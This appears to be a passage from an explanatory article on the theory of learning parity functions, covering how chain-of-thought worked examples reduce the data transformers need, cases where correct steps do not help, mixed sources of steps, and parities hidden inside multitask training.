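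Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can learn parities efficiently from intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues showed in the same year that these steps reduce the number of examples a transformer needs from exponential to polynomial.

*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each step is wrong with probability η and an error carries over into all later totals. With ten relevant bits and η = 0.1, the final answer is wrong 45% of the time. Identifying ten bits out of a thousand from final answers alone would take over 9,000 examples, even with unlimited computing time. But the sum of two neighboring totals is affected by the noise in only one step, so it matches one relevant bit 90% of the time. If the teacher always adds the bits in the same order, about 60 worked examples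 are enough, and the learner only has to compare each step with each input bit.

The teacher can also add the bits in a different order for each example, and the learner may not know which order the teacher used. Ten bits can be added in 3.6 million orders. Joshi and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the individual bits from the totals, adds them as ±1 numbers, and measures how strongly each input bit correlates with this sum. The number of examples it needs grows as k·log d instead of log d. For ten bits out of a thousand, it needs roughly 1,100 examples.

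They also trained four-layer transformers on correct steps for parities of 50, 75 and 90 bits out of 100, and all reached 100% accuracy, whether the order was fixed or random. There are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 bits out of 100, whereas the tasks in the earlier experiments without steps had at most a few hundred thousand candidates. The number of examples needed hardly depended on the length of the parity when the order was fixed, but grew about in proportion to it when the order was random.

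### When correct steps do not help

Worked examples are useful only if the steps contain information that the final answer does not. Joshi and colleagues prove this for a model that generates one bit at a time. Each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits is at least 0, and the last bit generated is the answer. If one such model generated all the steps, linear programming can find, in polynomial time, weights that reproduce them.

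Suppose two models give the same answers but take different steps, and the learner sees one model's steps when the answer is 0 and the other's when it is 1. Joshi and colleagues construct pairs of models for which anyone who knows the final answer could write out these steps without knowing the weights. Learning from these steps is therefore as hard as learning from the answers alone, even though every step is correct and the learner knows which model wrote it.

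In a second construction, the steps for each example come from one of several models, chosen at random, and the learner is not told which. The models all run the same list of checks, but each starts at a different place in the list. If the answer is 1, exactly one check succeeds, and otherwise none do. Across the mixture, the successful check is equally likely to appear at any position, so a learner could again generate the steps from the answer. If the examples were sorted by source, a modest number from any one model would be enough to learn from.

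Both results assume that quantum computers cannot solve certain lattice problems in time 2^o(n), an assumption that would also make LWE hard. (A separate assumption about local pseudorandom generators gives similar results.) Neither result applies to the parities above, whose steps reveal the relevant bits in any order.

Mixed sources are less of a problem if the learner can ask for more steps during training. Joshi and colleagues give an algorithm that requests a small batch from one source, trains on it, and then draws the next batch at random from the whole sample, with more weight on the examples it got wrong. The source can change from batch to batch, and the number of worked examples needed from each source does not depend on the final accuracy.

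### Parities inside larger tasks

A model may do well on average because most of its training tasks are easy, and still fail on a hidden parity. Agarwala and colleagues trained single networks on many tasks, with part of the input serving as a code for the task. Suppose seven code bits select one of 128 tasks, one of which is a parity of ten hidden bits. A network that learns the other 127 perfectly and guesses on the parity is right 99.6% of the time, so a test of overall accuracy would hardly show the failure.

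The lower bound still applies to this combined task. To solve LPN, someone can attach the parity's code to the LPN examples and generate examples for the other 127 tasks with the same label noise. If a learner gets the overall error below 1/512, its error on the parity is below 1/4, and the voting method then recovers the secret. So if LPN is hard for parities of this kind, reaching that accuracy is hard too.

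This is also possible when the raw data are biased, because the bits that matter for a task may be the output of a hash function or a compression program, which is close to uniform even when its input is not.

A target with a low leap can also contain a parity. Abbe and colleagues describe one that adds a parity to a weighted sum of the relevant bits. The weights show which bits are relevant and which of them belong to the parity, so the leap is 1. But the network still has to compute the parity, which may be hard for an ordinary network if the parity is long.

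Training on other tasks can make a parity easier to learn if they involve the same bits. Suppose a code bit c selects either the parity of x1 to x5 or the parity of x1 to x10. The combined target has a leap of 5, while the longer parity alone has a leap of 10. For d = 1000, the number of examples that SGD is conjectured to need falls from 10^27 to 10^12. If the other task uses unrelated bits, the leap stays at 10.
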